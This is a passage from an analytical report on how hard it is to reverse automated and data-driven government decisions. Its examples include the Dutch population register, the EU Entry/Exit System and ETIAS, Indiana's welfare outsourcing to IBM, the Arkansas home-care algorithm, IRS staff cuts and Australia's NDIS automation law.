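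The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA for details of the data behind the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only its clients made decisions.

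The court disagreed. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise people would often get no explanation of their score, because the lender usually cannot give one and the agency would have no duty to.

EU law generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. One exception is when a national law permits the decision and protects the person's interests. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether that exception applied to SCHUFA.

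The ruling does not apply to US mortgages, but its test shows that a score can play different roles within one procedure. Fannie Mae sets its fee directly from the score and a few facts about the loan, so the score might well count as a decision about the price. The case for treating the score as a decision about whether Fannie Mae will buy the loan would be weaker, because that depends on a wider assessment.

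## How do shared government data make a decision harder to take back?

When agencies share data, one agency's mistake can cause wrong decisions at several others, and correcting the original entry does not cancel those decisions. American mortgage lenders all relied on one credit score, but government agencies more often rely on one register, an official list of people, vehicles or border crossings that one body maintains for many users. The register also becomes harder to switch off or replace as more agencies rely on it.

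### How a clerk's finding becomes a fact elsewhere

The Dutch population register, the Basisregistratie Personen (BRP), holds the official address of everyone who lives in the Netherlands. Municipalities maintain it, and its users include the tax administration, the police, the vehicle authority and two national benefits agencies. According to *Doelmatigheid van de BRP* (2019), a study of how efficiently agencies use the register, these users all work from the same "administrative reality".

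An entry in the Dutch population register is often itself a decision. People who expect to spend at least two-thirds of the coming year outside the Netherlands must tell their municipality before they leave. If they don't, the municipality can investigate and record them as departed. Gemeenteblad's *Beschikking opname gegevens van vertrek in de basisregistratie personen (BRP)* (2025) is one such decision and covers a list of residents.

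The clerk who records that someone has left the country may know that the evidence was little more than unanswered letters. A benefits office in another city receives the record without any file on the letters. The law generally requires its staff to use the register's data, so they treat the person as having left.

Widlak, in *Deep dive in de digitale kooi*, calls decisions that use other organisations' data "automated network decisions" and considers them the core of today's bureaucracy. His earlier article with Rik Peeters, *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018), studied the Dutch register to examine how such systems exclude people. The title adapts the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage" of rules and procedures that individuals cannot control. In a digital cage, software and data links replace the written rules and restrict officials as well as citizens.

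*Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) retells one of Peeters and Widlak's cases, in which a public body registered a woman's car incorrectly and the entry led to large, false tax debts at several organisations. Nobody told her about the entry, and she could not find out who had made the mistake or which organisation could correct it. An abstract for a talk by Widlak, published by the Dutch computer users' association NLUUG, describes a woman called Esther who spent too much time abroad and lost entitlements ranging from her parking permit to her right to vote.

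### One wrong entry at three organisations

Correcting the register is not enough. Suppose a municipality wrongly records that Noor, who still lives in Utrecht, left the country on 1 March. On 1 July the municipality corrects the entry.

| Organisation | What it did because of the entry | What it still has to do after 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | Stopped her rent allowance of €300 a month | Withdraw its decision and pay €1,200 |
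| Health insurer | Cancelled her policy from 1 March | Restore the policy retroactively and pay a €900 hospital bill from April |
| Tax office | Removed a tax credit worth €400 | Issue a new assessment and refund €400 |

A good register sends the correction to every user, so all three organisations may have the right address by the next morning. But the benefits office's decision to stop the allowance is separate, and it stays in force until somebody there withdraws it. If the office's software uses a new address only for future payments, Noor will get her allowance again from July but will never receive the missing €1,200.

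Some copies may also stay wrong. An office that downloaded the register in April for an annual calculation will keep the old entry until its next download. Results calculated from the wrong entry are harder to find than copies of it. If the tax office passes Noor's assessment to a student grants agency, that agency receives a wrong figure for her income, with no sign that a wrong address caused it. Where staff can only attach a note to a withdrawn decision, as in some of the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, another agency may receive the data without the note.

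The date from which a correction takes effect also matters. If the municipality records that Noor has lived in Utrecht since 1 July, instead of cancelling her departure, every organisation can correctly point out that she was officially abroad for four months.

Noor has to recover €2,500 from three organisations, each with its own forms and deadlines. Dutch law normally gives people six weeks to object to an official decision. Agencies send their letters to the address in the register, and Noor had no registered address from March to July, so she may learn of the decisions only after those six weeks have passed.

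### How often is the register wrong?

In the 2021–22 session, a member of the liberal VVD party told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that about 94% of the information in the register was correct. The other 6% covers every kind of information, so it does not show how many people have a wrong address or how many of them lost money as a result. *Correctiepunt Basisregistraties*, a Dutch report on a possible correction desk for the government's base registers, describes the scale of the problem as hard to estimate. It also finds that people often cannot correct an error or limit its consequences.

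Many of these problems come from people's living situations rather than typing mistakes. The 2016 report *Een mens leeft een systeem niet* has separate sections on people who live somewhere but may not register there, people who live nowhere, and people at risk of losing their registration. A homeless person can register a postal address, for example with a relative or the Salvation Army. Without one, it is hard to get health insurance, social assistance or a place on a housing list. In Belgium and the Netherlands, bank accounts, jobs and driving licences can also depend on an address, according to *Burdens on the gateway to the state* by Robben, Peeters and colleagues.

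One person's entry can also affect someone else's benefits, because many allowances depend on who lives in a household. In the 2020–21 session, another member told the Tweede Kamer that anyone could register at an address without the residents' knowledge, and that the residents might then have to repay benefits.

Wrong entries can also cost the government money. Someone who has moved abroad but is still registered at a Dutch address may keep receiving an allowance. An agency that stopped trusting the register would avoid some wrongful refusals, but it would need another way to detect such payments.

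### Britain's online-only immigration status

Britain has made an online record the only proof of immigration status for millions of people. The EU Settlement Scheme, which opened fully in March 2019, gave most EU citizens already living in the country a digital status and no card. The Home Office then extended this to other migrants, whose residence permits mostly expired at the end of 2024. About four million people had to switch from a physical document to an online status, called an eVisa.

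People with a digital immigration status in the UK prove it to an employer by logging in to a government website and creating a code. The employer enters the code and sees whatever the Home Office's records show at that moment. In March 2024 the Guardian reported, from leaked documents, that more than 76,000 people had a wrong name, photograph or immigration status in the department's database. In some cases the department had mixed up two people's details.

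A worker could show an employer a correct residence card even when the database was wrong. With an eVisa, she can lose a job offer because of the same database error, and correcting the record a month later does not restore the offer. However, an eVisa cannot get lost in the post, and a forged one would be unlikely to fool an employer who checks the code.

The Home Office kept a temporary fallback by letting people travel with expired permits during the first months of 2025. Such a fallback gets less useful over time because an old card cannot show a status granted after it was printed, and people who arrived later never had one. To restore a lasting alternative, the government would have to resume issuing documents to everyone who wanted them.

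### The EU's Entry/Exit System

In most European countries, the Entry/Exit System (EES) registers non-EU nationals who visit for up to 90 days in any 180. The EU adopted it in 2017, began using it on 12 October 2025 and declared it fully operational on 10 April 2026. According to the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026), the EES replaces passport stamps at all EU external border crossings except those of Cyprus and Ireland.

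The Entry/Exit System stores each traveller's passport data, facial image and fingerprints, along with a record of each entry and exit. For travellers who need a visa, it uses the fingerprints already held in the EU's Visa Information System. It also automatically calculates how long a person may stay (Romanian Border Police, *The Entry/Exit System has become operational at European level*, 2026).

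By the end of March 2026, the Entry/Exit System (EES) had recorded more than 45 million crossings, and border guards had refused entry to over 24,000 people (Wahl 2026, *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*). The number of recorded crossings later passed 145 million, according to *El sistema de entrada y salida está en pleno funcionamiento*. If one record in 1,000 were wrong, more than 145,000 records would contain errors.

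A missing record can do as much harm as a false one. If a tourist arrives on 1 May and flies home on 20 May, but the airport fails to record her exit, the system will count her as having overstayed from 30 July, the 91st day. EU border law lets her show otherwise with credible evidence, such as a boarding pass, if she still has one.

The EES caused long queues. Border posts could reduce biometric checks at busy times until 6 September, but airports and airlines wanted the EU to go further. In July, the EU refused to suspend the system, although it acknowledged problems at 20 "difficult spots" (Corry, 2026, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*). In August, authorities said they had to switch the system off when it was overwhelmed (Macdonald, 2026, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*).

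The immigration services firm Newland Chase (2026) told its clients that border authorities could no longer reduce the checks after that date. But *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026) reports that officials had informally allowed nine countries to delay full checks indefinitely, after insisting that there would be no extension. In early December the travel industry still called the waiting times "unacceptable", according to *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* (Cudahy, 2026).

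Switching off part of this system at an individual border post was quite easy because guards could still inspect passports, but abandoning it everywhere would be much harder.

### ETIAS and its screening rules

ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, will decide in advance whether people who do not need a visa may travel to Europe. An authorisation will cost €20 and last up to three years. AARP's *5 Things to Know About ETIAS, Likely Delayed to 2027* lists some of the questions applicants will have to answer, including ones about their education, occupation, travel to conflict zones and criminal convictions.

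Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, software will compare each application with several databases:

- the Entry/Exit System, for earlier overstays and refusals of entry
- the Visa Information System, for earlier visa decisions
- the Schengen Information System, which lists wanted people and people banned from entry
- records held by the police organisations Europol and Interpol, including Interpol's list of lost and stolen passports
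- a watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or other serious crimes

The software will then apply screening rules, which compare the applicant with groups that officials consider risky. A unit at the EU's border agency, Frontex, defines each group by a combination of features such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. For example, if statistics showed that men in their twenties from a certain city often overstayed, a rule could flag new applicants who fit that description, even if they had never broken a law.

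If nothing matches, the software will approve the application, usually within minutes. If something matches, staff will check whether the match is real. If it is, an official in one of the participating countries will decide. This can take up to 30 days. The software can therefore approve applications by itself but cannot refuse them. How much this protects applicants will depend on how closely officials examine the matches.

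If the tourist with the missing exit record applied for an ETIAS authorisation, the software would find her supposed overstay and send the case to an official. If the official refused her, ETIAS would store the refusal, and the software would find both the overstay and the refusal when she next applied. Correcting the exit record would not withdraw the refusal.

This cannot happen yet, because ETIAS has not started. In March 2025 EU ministers scheduled the launch for the last quarter of 2026, and in December 2025 the EU's IT agency was still planning for that date, according to eu-LISA's *EES-ETIAS Advisory Group reviews progress*. In the summer of 2026 the EU removed the date from the official website (The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (2026)). There was still no new date in mid-October, when *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control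 warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) attributed the delay to the Entry/Exit System. Even after the launch, the EU will relax the requirement during two transitional periods of six months each.

The delay to ETIAS also keeps the Entry/Exit System easier to reverse. If a border post stops recording travellers today, the gap mainly affects later border checks. Once ETIAS is running, each gap will also affect decisions about who may travel. The Entry/Exit System could therefore become harder to switch off on the day ETIAS starts, even though the system itself will not have changed.

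### Is a central register easier to reverse?

Agencies can exchange data directly with one another or through a central register. If n agencies all exchange data directly, they need n(n − 1)/2 links, because each agency connects to n − 1 others and each link serves two agencies. With a central register, they need only n links, one for each agency.

| Agencies | Links if every pair exchanges data | Links with a central register |
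|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 7 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
| 30 | 435 | 30 |

The figures in the middle column are maximums, since many agencies have no reason to exchange data. The savings from a central register are still large, but every agency then depends on it. Which design is easier to reverse depends on the kind of reversal.

| Reversal | Direct exchange | Central register |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a data source | Affects at most n − 1 other agencies, which keep their other sources | Affects all n agencies |
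| Restoring a working alternative | Other agencies' copies may help, although they may disagree | Requires a complete spare copy or a new register |
| Changing a rule, such as what counts as an address | Agencies may have to revise the agreement for every link | The register changes one definition, but all n agencies may have to adapt |
| Correcting past decisions | Staff have to trace the error from agency to agency | One log can show who received the wrong entry |

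A central register usually makes it easier to correct past decisions and change rules, while direct exchange makes it easier to switch off a source and restore an alternative. The register has this advantage only if it logs who uses its data. Without a log, an error spreads to everyone who uses the register, and there is no way to find out who relied on the wrong data.

An agency can also use a central register without relying on it completely. In 2019 the Dutch student finance agency DUO, the successor to the student grants office that Bovens and Zouridis studied, deliberately did not treat the population register as its only primary source and had no specific plans to change this soon. The disadvantage is that DUO's records and the register can differ, and someone then has to find out which is right.

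### What shared data make easier

Without shared data, Noor would have to prove her address to the benefits office, the insurer and the tax office separately, and again every time she moved, with a chance of a mistake on each form. *Burgers tussen wal en schip* (2015), a Dutch study based on 23 expert interviews, a survey of 1,500 people and interviews with 15 people who had run into problems, found that digitisation prevents many errors because fewer people have to copy data by hand. But it also found that a wrong entry in a base register can now do much more harm, because the systems are directly connected.

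The benefit probably depends on how complicated the program is. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of US unemployment insurance, found that automation made simpler programs more accurate but could increase errors in complex ones. An address is a fairly simple fact to share, but whether two people count as a couple for a particular allowance is more complicated because different laws may define a couple differently.

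Shared data can also make mass correction faster. Suppose a software fault in a government register records 500 people as having left the country, and seven agencies receive each entry. If the register logs every change and every recipient, its staff can send the agencies a complete list of the 3,500 affected entries in one day. Without a log, each of the 500 people has to notice the problem and contact up to seven agencies. The Robodebt refunds were quick because staff could draw up a similar list.

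The agencies would still have to find the decisions they had based on each entry, which requires them to record the data behind their decisions. They would also have to reopen those decisions without waiting for an objection. A draft Dutch law would create a national reporting point for errors in government registers. People could then avoid having to search for the right office, but Noor would get her €2,500 back only if the three organisations also reopened their decisions.

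## What happens when the staff who could do the work by hand are gone?

An agency that has lost the staff who decided cases by hand can switch off its software, but it cannot quickly restore a working alternative. Indiana needed more than a year to move decisions back to local offices in the counties it had automated. Without those staff, an agency also takes longer to correct past decisions, because someone has to reopen each case and judge it again.

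Institutional reliance means the staffing, skills, budgets, laws and habits that an organisation has arranged around a procedure. For staff, it typically builds up like this:

1. The agency books the savings in advance, often to justify buying the software.
2. It cuts posts to achieve those savings.
3. Experienced people leave, because many of them can retire or easily find other work.
4. Training stops, since there are few newcomers to train.
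5. New managers arrive who have never decided a case and know the work only through the system's reports.

Early on, the agency can return to manual decisions if it gives up the savings from automation. Once the staff who made those decisions are gone, it may no longer know what a good decision looks like, because reports usually give the number of cases closed but not how many were decided correctly.

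### Indiana hands its caseworkers to a contractor

Under Indiana's ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, signed in December 2006, people would apply for food stamps, Medicaid and other aid online or through a call centre, without having to meet a caseworker. IBM and its partners collected the documents and recommended a decision, and a state employee approved it, because federal law let only state staff authorise food stamps.

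In March 2007, more than 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 state employees who did this work moved to one of IBM's partners, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Outsourcing plan for Indiana’s welfare system begins with state workers’ switch* (2007). The state guaranteed them jobs because Texas had lost most of its experienced caseworkers in a similar project. Zach Main, who ran the Indiana division, told Government Technology that Texas had thought it could replace those caseworkers with "$8-per-hour people off the street".

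Federal officials asked Indiana for a plan in case it kept too few staff of its own. Main was counting on rehiring the former caseworkers if necessary. Celia Hagert, of a policy research group in Texas, replied that the state could not guarantee those workers would still be available.

A service centre took over paperwork that county offices had handled. Indiana Daily Student's *27 Indiana counties next up for privatized welfare* (2008) reports that the centre received about 40,000 faxes and 40,000 posted documents a week from the first 12 counties. Different workers handled different steps of a claim, so no caseworker followed a family from start to finish.

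The centres lost documents, kept callers waiting and made too many errors processing benefits, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal. A recession, several natural disasters and unexpectedly high demand for a new state health plan added to the work. In January 2009 the welfare agency's new head, Anne Murphy, stopped the rollout. By then it had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties, and the other 33 still used face-to-face casework (*Indiana releases details of new welfare system*).

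The state then designed a mixed model called Hybrid. Applicants could still apply online, but local offices decided claims again and saw more people in person. IBM and the state could not agree on a price for the change, and in October 2009 the state cancelled the contract. It kept most of IBM's partners and managed them itself, so it did not have to replace everyone who had left in 2007.

Even so, the change was slow. The mixed model started in ten counties in January 2010 and had reached 37 by September. The agency scheduled the remaining automated regions for February 2011, 16 months after the cancellation, according to the Indiana Family & Social Services Administration's *FY12-13 Biennium Budget* (2010). The slow pace was not due only to a shortage of staff, because the federal government also wanted two months of data from each region before it approved the next.

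The agency credited the mixed model with better results, but its own figures for late applications give only partial support.

| Regions | Late applications, December 2009 | Late applications, November 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the mixed model during 2010 | 7,818 | 1,151 | −85% |
| Still automated | 7,409 | 1,661 | −78% |
| Never automated | 10,792 | 4,238 | −61% |

The backlog fell everywhere, including in regions that had not changed their procedure. The mixed model may have helped, but most of the improvement probably came from something else, such as extra staff or closer attention from managers.

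### Who pays for the new staff?

Indiana and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010. A trial judge sided with IBM in 2012. Four years later the state's highest court ruled that IBM had broken the contract, partly because it consistently missed deadlines for handling cases (Indiana Office of Court Services' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016)). The Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporion v. State of Indiana* (2019) was the final ruling, issued in June 2019, almost ten years after the contract was cancelled. It upheld damages of $128 million, minus about $49.5 million that the state owed IBM for equipment and for taking over its subcontracts.

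The state had also asked for $36.5 million to pay 98 new employees. The Indiana Court of Appeals refused in *Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp. v. State*. It found that 50 new managers essentially returned the state to its staffing levels before the contract, and that IBM did not have to leave the state better off than if the contract had worked. The state had hired the other 48 before the cancellation to try to save the project, and had not shown that IBM's breach caused the expense.

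The claim would have been hard to collect in any case, because the contract limited direct damages to $125 million and the state's other costs had already reached that limit. A government that wants its supplier to pay for rebuilding a workforce would have to include that in the original contract.

### Arkansas had nurses but no approved method

Arkansas still had staff who could do the work by hand, but they were not allowed to. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgment to set the hours of home care that disabled people on Medicaid received. The state then replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to a questionnaire. Seven recipients sued in January 2017, saying the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

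On 14 May 2018 a judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because the state had not properly announced the new method before adopting it. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the claimants, argued that nurses could simply go back to making the decisions. The department had taken away the nurses' discretion only two and a half years earlier, and apparently still employed nurses who could assess people.

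But the federal government pays about 70% of the program's cost and has to approve its methods. In June a federal official wrote that the state could not let nurses decide the hours at their discretion (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*). Legal Aid replied that federal rules did not require an algorithm and that the official might not have known all the facts. The department said it now had no lawful way to enrol anyone.

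In mid-June, 870 applications were waiting. The backlog grew by about 90 a week, to almost 2,400 by 8 October, when the judge let the state use the algorithm again under a properly adopted rule. More than 2,800 people already in the program were overdue for their annual assessment, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in 2019. The state replaced the algorithm with a different method in January 2019. The three years that Johnson and colleagues give for its abandonment therefore include a five-month ban followed by about three months of renewed use.

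The replacement took about eight months to put in place and was not clearly better. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by opponents of the algorithm, says that the new method also relied on algorithms and found 30% of the people in the program ineligible for any care. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three people who had lost their care while appealing (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023)).

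### The IRS cuts staff before the technology is ready

The IRS is still replacing its decades-old master file, but many of its staff have already left, and the agency now expects technology to make up for them. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026), by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, counts 31,273 departures between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of the workforce. Most of those who left accepted offers to resign or retire, which the government made to shrink its workforce.

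The IRS's losses were largest where experience matters. It lost a third of its revenue agents, who audit taxpayers, and 40% of its employees aged 55 or older. The IT department lost 29% of its staff and transferred many others to another office. In autumn 2025 the IRS sent termination notices to 274 people in its training and personnel offices, though court orders later cancelled the notices.

The IRS's budget proposal for 2027 already counts on saving $777 million by employing 4,875 fewer people, while hiring 1,132 for other work. According to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026), the agency acknowledged that without modernisation it would be "unable to sustain performance with a reduced headcount". The article also cites a warning from Congress's auditors that the loss of AI specialists made the agency's AI projects more likely to fail.

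IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano told lawmakers in March that about 75,000 employees was the right number, although nobody had done an assessment to confirm it (Government Executive, 2026). He also said he had never found a document justifying the earlier, larger number. By October he was promoting an "AI-first IRS". Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year but its headcount had hardly changed. Roughly as many people must therefore have left.

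Evidence on how well the smaller IRS performs is mixed. The agency said it met its goals for the 2026 filing season with 27% fewer staff (Heckman 2026, *Less people and better results*). Before the season, however, it had obtained special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly, according to an internal memo seen by NOTUS. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Processing returns is largely automated, while auditing takes more judgment, so software may have made up for missing staff in processing but not in auditing. One year of figures is not enough to establish this.

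An agency can also lose experienced staff without its headcount falling. In November, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reported the inspector general's view that staff numbers were in line with historical levels but that many experienced people had left. An agency can refill posts within a year or two and still have nobody who remembers how to handle an unusual case.

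### Can a reviewer still judge a case alone?

Governments often require an official to review what software recommends, but that official may not be a reliable fallback. Ben Green's 2022 review covers 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. According to Dedyaev's summary, this oversight often fails to provide meaningful control, and the official may lend legitimacy to the software's output instead of correcting it.

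Green's finding is about whether reviewers catch errors. It does not show that they have lost skills they once had (deskilling). A reviewer may know how to judge a case but have only two minutes for it, or never see the original documents. More time or access to the documents would help her at once, but a reviewer who has forgotten how to assess a claim needs retraining. Indiana, Arkansas and the IRS published figures on staff and backlogs, but these are not enough to distinguish lost skills from a lack of time or information.

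Routine statistics would not show that reviewers had lost the ability to judge cases. Suppose the software decides 95% of cases correctly. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will also be right 95% of the time, and her record will look excellent to her manager. To test whether she can still judge cases, the agency could give her 100 old ones without the software's answers, including 50 that the software got wrong. If she decides only half of the 100 correctly, the agency can't rely on her to do the work by hand.

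### How long would it take to rebuild a staff?

The time needed to rebuild a staff that can do the work by hand depends on how many people left, how many would return, and how many newcomers the remaining staff can train at once. The IRS invited back 1,262 people who had taken a resignation offer, and 422 of them, about a third, had returned by January 2026.

Suppose a benefits office had 300 caseworkers before it automated, and a third of those who left agree to return. Finding the first newcomers takes four months, and training them takes six. Because experienced staff must also decide claims, the office can train only one newcomer at a time for every four experienced caseworkers. The hiring and training times are invented, and the example ignores further departures.

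| Caseworkers who left | Who return | Newcomers needed | Newcomers trained at a time | Rounds of training | Months to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 33 | 66 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 58 | 2 | 16 |
| 200 | 67 | 133 | 41 | 4 | 28 |

An office that has lost 200 people, two-thirds of its staff, has more newcomers to train and fewer people to train them. Replacing those 200 would take 28 months if training takes six months, and 52 months if it takes a year. High turnover also adds time. A union official in Indiana said that as many as 35% of the state's caseworkers had left in some earlier years. If newly trained staff left at that rate, an office with six-month training would need a fifth round of it, and the total would rise from 28 months to 34.

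These estimates are probably too low for an old system, because the IRS was inviting back people who had left within the past year. Ten years after automation, many former caseworkers will have retired or settled in other careers, and those who return will have to learn a decade of new rules. An agency can therefore lose the ability to restore manual work even if nobody changes the software.

### Can freed staff move to harder cases?

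Supporters of automation reply that software can handle simple claims and leave staff more time for difficult ones. This would help people whose circumstances do not fit the standard rules. Staff could also take over if the software had to be withdrawn, since they would still be deciding claims by hand, though they might need a refresher on ordinary ones.

The argument that automation frees staff for harder cases holds only if the agency keeps their posts, because a salary it has saved can't also pay someone to handle those cases. The IRS's proposed saving of $777 million comes from having fewer employees, so that part of the gain from technology will not free anyone for difficult work.

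In February 2026 the IRS moved 1,173 employees from other units, without their consent, to help taxpayers during the filing season. More than half held grades that often go to senior, supervisory or highly specialised staff, and many were assigned entry-level work such as answering phones. The agency planned the reassignments to last 120 days but later extended most of them.

Indiana came closer to what supporters describe when it moved workers from call centres to county offices, where they could sit down with people who needed help. But it did so to repair a failed system, and had to pay for more staff and office space than the original plan allowed.

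## How does the law make automated procedures harder or easier to reverse?

An agency that still has the staff to decide cases by hand may also need legal permission to do so. Arkansas, for example, had nurses but no approved method for them to use. The law can also determine who may change a faulty rule, whether an appeal can correct a decision, and how much disruption a judge is willing to cause. Australia's disability insurance scheme shows several of these effects, as parliament has changed the law twice since 2024 to allow calculated budgets and automated decisions.

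### Calculated budgets for disability support

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as home care, therapy and wheelchairs for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Each participant has a plan with a budget. Staff at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) currently use software to help draft these plans and can then change the drafts.

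In October 2024, parliament allowed a different method called new framework planning. The NDIA's *a new way of planning* explains that staff must work out the budget by applying a fixed method to the results of a needs assessment. The steps, as set out in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), are:

1. An NDIA assessor interviews the participant about 12 areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and records how much support the person needs in each.
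2. The assessor fills in a questionnaire about the person's circumstances, including help from family.
3. If necessary, the assessor completes one or more of 23 further assessments, for example on diabetes or home modifications.
4. Another official, the delegate, checks that the report is complete and follows the rules.
5. The agency calculates the budget from hours of support, set prices or quotes, depending on the type of support.
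6. The delegate reviews the budget and approves the plan.

The Guardian article *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, December 2025) reported on an internal briefing for several hundred staff. A director told them that the calculated budget was "not a recommendation". The delegate could accept the assessment behind it or ask for a new one, but could not change the amount. A manager added that, according to legal advice, the tribunal that hears appeals could order the agency to repeat an assessment but would lose its current power to alter a plan itself.

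The agency replied that this was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would do the assessments. It says on its website that trained staff will always approve plans. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), participants can still ask for an internal review and then go to the tribunal.

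The briefing can be accurate even if all of this is true. A delegate who cannot change a budget can still approve it, and people can still appeal to a tribunal, even if it can do less for them. The method would remain an automated decision procedure, because the calculated amount largely determines the decision.

Suppose the new method gives Mei $40,000 a year because it allows too few hours of help at night, and she convinces the tribunal that she needs $55,000. Today the tribunal can put $55,000 in her plan. Under the new method, if the legal advice is right, the tribunal could only send her back for another assessment. That could correct a mistake in how her needs were assessed, but if the mistake is in the formula, the same needs would produce about $40,000 again.

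The tribunal currently corrects many agency decisions. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency, and the decision changed in 73% of them, or about 5,200. The 73% figure covers only decisions that people appealed, so it does not show how often the agency is wrong overall.

The new method has not started. The agency first planned to introduce it in September 2025 (NDIA, *An update on changes to NDIS*), and then in mid-2026. After a consultation, the government moved the date to 1 April 2027 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *NDIS Rules public consultation on new framework planning*). Adults will move to the new plans in stages until 31 December 2030 (the department's *New framework planning*).

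The government can still change the method easily. In August 2026 the department had not yet published the details of the budget calculation, and it was still asking when delegates should arrange a second assessment. Even after April 2027, the agency will need staff who can make plans the old way until everyone has moved to the new method, so it will be able to fall back on the old one until probably around the end of 2030.

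### What the 2026 law lets a computer decide

Parliament passed a second law on 19 August 2026, and the governor-general signed it the next day, according to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). The law is mainly meant to slow the growth of spending on the scheme, but one part allows the agency's chief executive to let computer programs make decisions and take other official actions. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains how this works, though it describes the bill as it stood shortly before the Senate's last amendments.

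The law lists four sections under which a computer may act. One concerns the contents of old-style plans, and the other three concern claims and payments. The list does not include the new planning method. The minister can add sections, but the memorandum says more work is needed before anyone decides whether to automate the new method. The government is also considering automated checks of applicants' age and residency.

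For payments, the law partly authorizes what the agency already does. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, many with the help of software, and according to the memorandum, staff could not process that many by hand. At five minutes per claim, the work would take 55,000 hours a day, or more than 7,000 full-time staff. A later parliament could repeal the power to automate payments, but it would first have to find another way to pay claims.

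The law also covers decisions that require judgment. Before a computer can make one, the chief executive must write a kind of decision tree that lists circumstances a program can check objectively and the outcome that always follows from each. For example, the program might approve a claim for equipment if the item is cheap, on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan. A human decides any case that fits none of the listed circumstances.

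In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission on the original bill, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) objected that they knew of no Australian law that had expressly let computers make discretionary decisions. By 2024, Australia had 46 provisions allowing computers to make official decisions, but protections were inconsistent and often absent. Brennan and colleagues wanted parliament to leave discretionary decisions to humans, except where an automated decision clearly benefits the person affected.

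The decision tree partly addresses this objection, because unusual cases go to a human. But somebody has to notice that a case is unusual. If the tree has no question about recent strokes, the program will treat a claim from a participant who has just had one as routine.

### Protections, and a clause that keeps decisions valid

Several of the law's protections make decisions easier to correct. If the chief executive finds that a computer's decision was wrong, she can replace it and backdate the new decision to the day of the old one. People keep the same rights of review they would have against a human decision. Any notice the agency must already send has to mention that a computer made the decision, and the agency's annual report must describe the kinds of decisions that turned out to be wrong.

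The agency must also publish each decision tree seven days before adopting it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) says this gives participants time to understand the arrangements. A week is long enough for an advocacy group to spot an obvious mistake, but hardly long enough to test a complicated rule on real cases.

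Only the chief executive can replace a computer's decision, and she cannot delegate this power. If the agency made 100,000 automated decisions a day and got 0.1% wrong, she would have 100 decisions to replace every day. Brennan and colleagues expected a bottleneck, with few wrong decisions ever reaching her. She also has no duty to consider a request to replace a decision. People can still use the ordinary review process, but only where the law provides one.

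The law doesn't always provide a right of review. abilityNEWS's *Lawyers demand the right to challenge NDIS automations* reports that National Legal Aid told the Senate inquiry that existing NDIS law gives no such right if the agency wrongly raises a debt. Under the bill, participants who fail to keep the required records for three years would owe money for claims the agency has already paid. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this potentially "a very blunt instrument", according to the Parliamentary Library.

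The chief executive must take all reasonable steps, such as testing the software, to ensure that a computer's decisions are ones she could lawfully have made. The clause that matters most for mass correction keeps those decisions valid even if she fails to do so. The government argues in the Parliament of Australia's memorandum that doubt about thousands of decisions a day could disrupt payments to people who depend on them.

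This is a good reason, because most of those decisions will be correct payments that nobody wants to reopen. People can still go to court, and the clause does not protect a decision that is unlawful for another reason. But it can make many decisions harder to challenge at once. Suppose the agency never tested a program that rejected 20,000 claims. Lawyers might otherwise have used the missing tests to challenge all the rejections together, much as one legal defect undid the Robodebt debts, but under the clause they have to show that the rejections themselves were unlawful.

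### Who can change which rule?

Under the NDIS law, the difficulty of changing a rule depends on where the government has put it.

| Part of the procedure | Who can change it |
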